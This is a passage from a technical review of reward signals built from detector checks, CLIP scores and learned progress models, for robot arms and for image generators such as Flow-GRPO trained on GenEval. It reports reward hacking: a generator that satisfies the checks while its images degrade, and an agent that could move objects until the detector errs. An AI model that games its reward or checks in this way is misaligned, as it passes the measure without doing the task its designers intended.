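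In the ablation, agents rewarded only for reaching new stages succeeded 22.8% of the time at opening the box and picking up the block. Adding the current motion to the reward raised this to 29.7%, and adding progress within the motion raised it to 96.4%. So most of the gain came from the graded signal, which is a contrastive score. When Hung and colleagues left out the loss that teaches the model to recognise progress, success fell to 0.0%. This is lower than the 29.7% reached without progress in the reward, so a bad graded signal can cancel the benefit of correct checks.

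VICtoR is sensitive to the order of events. Hung and colleagues scored a video in which the arm reached for the block without first switching on the light and opening the drawer. LIV's score kept rising, while VICtoR's potential reflected the incomplete earlier stages. But the simulated scene contains only one block, so no task there depends on which of two similar objects is on top. The state check is a learned classifier rather than a rule for comparing bounding boxes, so it would have to learn that distinction from labelled crops.

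### GROVE: constraints computed from the simulator's state

*GROVE* (Cui, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combines a CLIP score with constraints for simulated humanoids and other bodies. The language model o1-preview receives the instruction and a list of the body's joints, and writes the constraints as code that computes a reward from the joints' positions and movements. The total reward is a weighted sum of this reward and the CLIP score.

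The constraints use the simulator's state, and a small network called Pose2CLIP predicts CLIP's image embedding directly from the pose. Neither part uses a detector, and policy training needs no camera images. Cui and colleagues trained Pose2CLIP on 1.7 million poses, each rendered realistically from five angles. If the CLIP score falls for eight steps in a row and ends below 0.1, the language model writes a new set of constraints.

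Thirty people rated how well the humanoid carried out five instructions, such as "conduct the orchestra", on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Reward | Completion | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP on simulator images | 6.11 | 59 min |
| Constraints only | 6.65 | 19 min |
| CLIP on simulator images, plus constraints | 6.95 | 47 min |
| CLIP predicted from pose | 6.79 | 16 min |
| CLIP predicted from pose, plus constraints written once | 7.27 | 7 min |
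| CLIP predicted from pose, plus constraints rewritten when needed | 7.92 | 7 min |

The two parts work better together than either does alone, though the differences are modest. *GROVE* had a much wider lead over the plain CLIP reward of Rocamonde and colleagues on a task of bowing at a right angle. It scored 6.3, while the CLIP reward scored 1.7, or 3.5 with improved textures. This task suits constraints particularly well because the angle of the body is easy to calculate from joint positions.

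None of the five instructions is a swap test, but a constraint could easily tell a raised left arm from a raised right one because the list of joints names them separately. The same approach would tell the two stacks apart in a simulator, where code can read each cube's position. On a real robot, the positions have to come from cameras or other sensors, which brings back the detector's errors.

In a weighted sum, a high CLIP score can also make up for a broken constraint. This hardly matters if the wrong stack scores 0.02 higher on CLIP and satisfying the constraint adds 1 at equal weight. But if the constraint is a graded score that differs by only 0.01 between the two states, the CLIP difference outweighs it and the wrong stack gets the higher reward. Adding a separate bonus only when every predicate holds avoids this problem at the goal.

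### Rewards from graphs of objects

More recent methods represent the whole scene as a graph, with objects as nodes and relations as edges. *Dex-One2Many* (2026), which teaches a robot hand from a single human demonstration, turns each predicate in the graph into a reward term. Predicates with a geometric meaning become distance functions. The method adds each stage's term to the reward when the task reaches that stage.

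*GORDON* (Protopapa, Buoso and colleagues, 2026) learns the reward from videos of demonstrations instead of using a written rule for each relation. It represents each frame as a graph, where every node has an object's type and bounding box and every edge has the distance between two boxes. A neural network turns the graph into an embedding, and the reward is higher the closer this embedding is to the average for the demonstrations' final frames. Some unfinished states are also close to this average, so a classifier adds a bonus when it recognises a finished task.

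For long tasks, the method also uses jumps in the learned reward to divide the demonstrations into stages, then trains a separate reward and policy for each stage. On four long tasks, agents succeeded 74.4% of the time on average. This was 35 percentage points more than with the best learned or language-guided alternative, and 25 more than with a hand-written reward with access to the simulator's state. The boxes came from a detector or from the simulator, depending on the environment.

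A graph can still lose the order of the cubes. If the detector labels both cubes "cube", the correct and swapped stacks have the same two nodes at the same two positions, joined by the same distance. The network combines the nodes without regard to their order, so both graphs get the same embedding and reward. Including colour in the object's type would remove the tie if the detector identifies the colour correctly.

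### GenEval's checks against human judgement

There is more direct evidence on detector checks from image generators, where researchers have compared the checks' results with human judgements and used the checks in training. GenEval's 553 prompts, such as "a photo of a bench left of a bear", cover single objects, pairs of objects, counting, colours, relative position and two objects in two colours. An image passes only if it matches every element of the prompt.

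Ghosh and colleagues collected 6,000 human annotations of 1,200 images. GenEval matched human judgments on 83% of images and a CLIP score matched them on 80%, while two annotators agreed on 88%. On the 860 images where all annotators gave the same verdict, GenEval matched it 91% of the time and CLIP 87%.

Ghosh and colleagues gave the CLIP score an advantage by choosing the threshold that best fitted people's answers for each kind of prompt. It did slightly better than GenEval on single objects and colours. GenEval did better on the other four kinds, by 22 points on counting and by a clear margin on position, but its kappa on two objects in two colours was only 0.49, against 0.47 for CLIP. Many of these two-colour images probably have a missing object or an obviously wrong colour, which a whole-image score can also detect. The human comparison therefore supports detector checks more strongly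 for position than for colour binding.

A check that agrees with human judgments on one set of images can disagree with them on another. Kamath and colleagues repeated the comparison with newer generators, using more than 23,000 annotations. GenEval scored Stable Diffusion 2.1, from 2022, at 44.8%, while people scored it at 42.5%. For Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, from 2025, the GenEval score was 75.4% and the human score was 93.1%.

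Most of the newer errors seem to be correct images that the checks reject. *EPIC* (2026), an image generation paper unrelated to EPIC distance, had GPT-5.5 re-examine 227 images that GenEval had rejected, and GPT-5.5 judged 190 of them correct. *Echo-4o* (2025) gives the example of a green hot dog, which the detector often rejects because hot dogs are rarely green. A designer who wants to reward an unusual object or arrangement should expect the same problem.

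Kamath and colleagues therefore keep the splitting but replace the detector. They turn each part of the prompt into a question for Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that answers questions about images, and combine the answers. This method scored a correct image above an incorrect one 94.5% of the time, against 92.4% when the same model answered one question about the whole prompt. Splitting still helps with a stronger model, but much less than it helps CLIP.

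### Training an image generator on the checks

*Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used GenEval's checks as a reward to train Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The generator makes a group of images for one prompt, and the checks score each image. Training then makes images that scored above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely.

The reward gives partial credit. For counting, it is 1 minus the relative error in the number of objects. For position and colour, part of the reward is for the right objects being in the image, and the rest is for their position or colours being right.

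The next table shows the share of images that passed, before and after training. For the last two columns, Liu and colleagues trained on 60 types of object and tested on 20 others.

| Kind of prompt | Before | After | New objects, before | New objects, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two objects | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.94 |
| Counting | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.53 | 0.86 |
| Colours | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
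| Position | 0.24 | 0.99 | 0.26 | 0.84 |
| Two objects in two colours | 0.52 | 0.86 | 0.47 | 0.77 |
| Overall | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.90 |

The gain on position is strong evidence that such a reward can teach arrangement. A reward that ignored order would give the same score to a bench left of a bear and a bear left of a bench, so it couldn't have raised the pass rate to 99%. The gain also extends to objects that were not in training.

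However, the same checks supplied both the reward and the test score, so the score could count images that pass the detector's check without matching the prompt. On T2I-CompBench++, a separate benchmark with different objects and relations, the score for relations in the picture plane rose from 0.29 to 0.54, while the score for relations in depth rose only from 0.37 to 0.45. The generator mainly learned relations in the picture plane, where GenEval's rule compares positions.

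There were clear signs of damage that the checks did not measure. To limit it, Liu and colleagues added a KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving too far from the original generator. The table compares training with and without the penalty on three automatic measures that estimate either image quality or how much people would like the image.

| Generator | GenEval | DeQA | Aesthetic score | ImageReward |
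|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.63 | 4.07 | 5.39 | 0.87 |
| Trained without the penalty | 0.95 | 2.77 | 4.93 | 0.44 |
| Trained with the penalty | 0.95 | 4.01 | 5.25 | 1.03 |

Without the penalty, the images scored just as high on GenEval but became much worse. The generator had learned to satisfy the predicates in ways that worsened aspects of the image they don't check. With the penalty, quality stayed close to the original, but Liu and colleagues acknowledge that some prompts still led to reward hacking.

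Kamath and colleagues' human comparison can't show how much of the 95% is real. They found that the checks are too strict with ordinary generators, but a generator trained on the checks may have learned where they are too lenient.

### From pictures to a moving arm

The main lesson for agents is that a detector and a rule about bounding boxes can give a reward that distinguishes two arrangements well enough to train on. However, agents will lack some of the conditions that made *Flow-GRPO* work.

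Its generator already placed objects correctly in about a quarter of the images, so a typical group contained both successes and failures to compare. A robot arm that starts with random movements almost never builds a stack. Giving it partial credit when the cubes are present won't help, because both are on the table from the start. The agent needs guidance about distance or progress, as VICtoR's ablation also suggests.

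The generator also started from a model trained on real pictures, and the KL penalty kept it close to that model. An agent that learns from scratch has no such model to stay close to. It can also move objects around until the detector makes a mistake, so the check has to stay correct in scenes unlike any its designer tested.

Detector checks are also slower than CLIP. The detector in *NegT2IBench* (2026), another benchmark for image generators, takes 0.78 seconds per image without batching, and VICtoR's detector and reward model together take about 0.08 seconds. Processing a million frames would take nine days with NegT2IBench's detector and about 21 hours with VICtoR's two models, compared with under an hour and a half with CLIP at 5 milliseconds per frame.

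A designer could reduce this computation by running the checks only when the gripper opens or the episode ends, and guiding the agent until then with a score that takes less compute. A CLIP reward could provide that score for the cubes, since it can measure progress towards a stack even if it can't distinguish which cube is on top. The bonus for passing the checks would have to be large enough that the agent can't earn more by keeping a wrong stack that scores highly. Before training, the designer should also test the checks on labelled images of both stacks, taken from the cameras and positions the agent will use.
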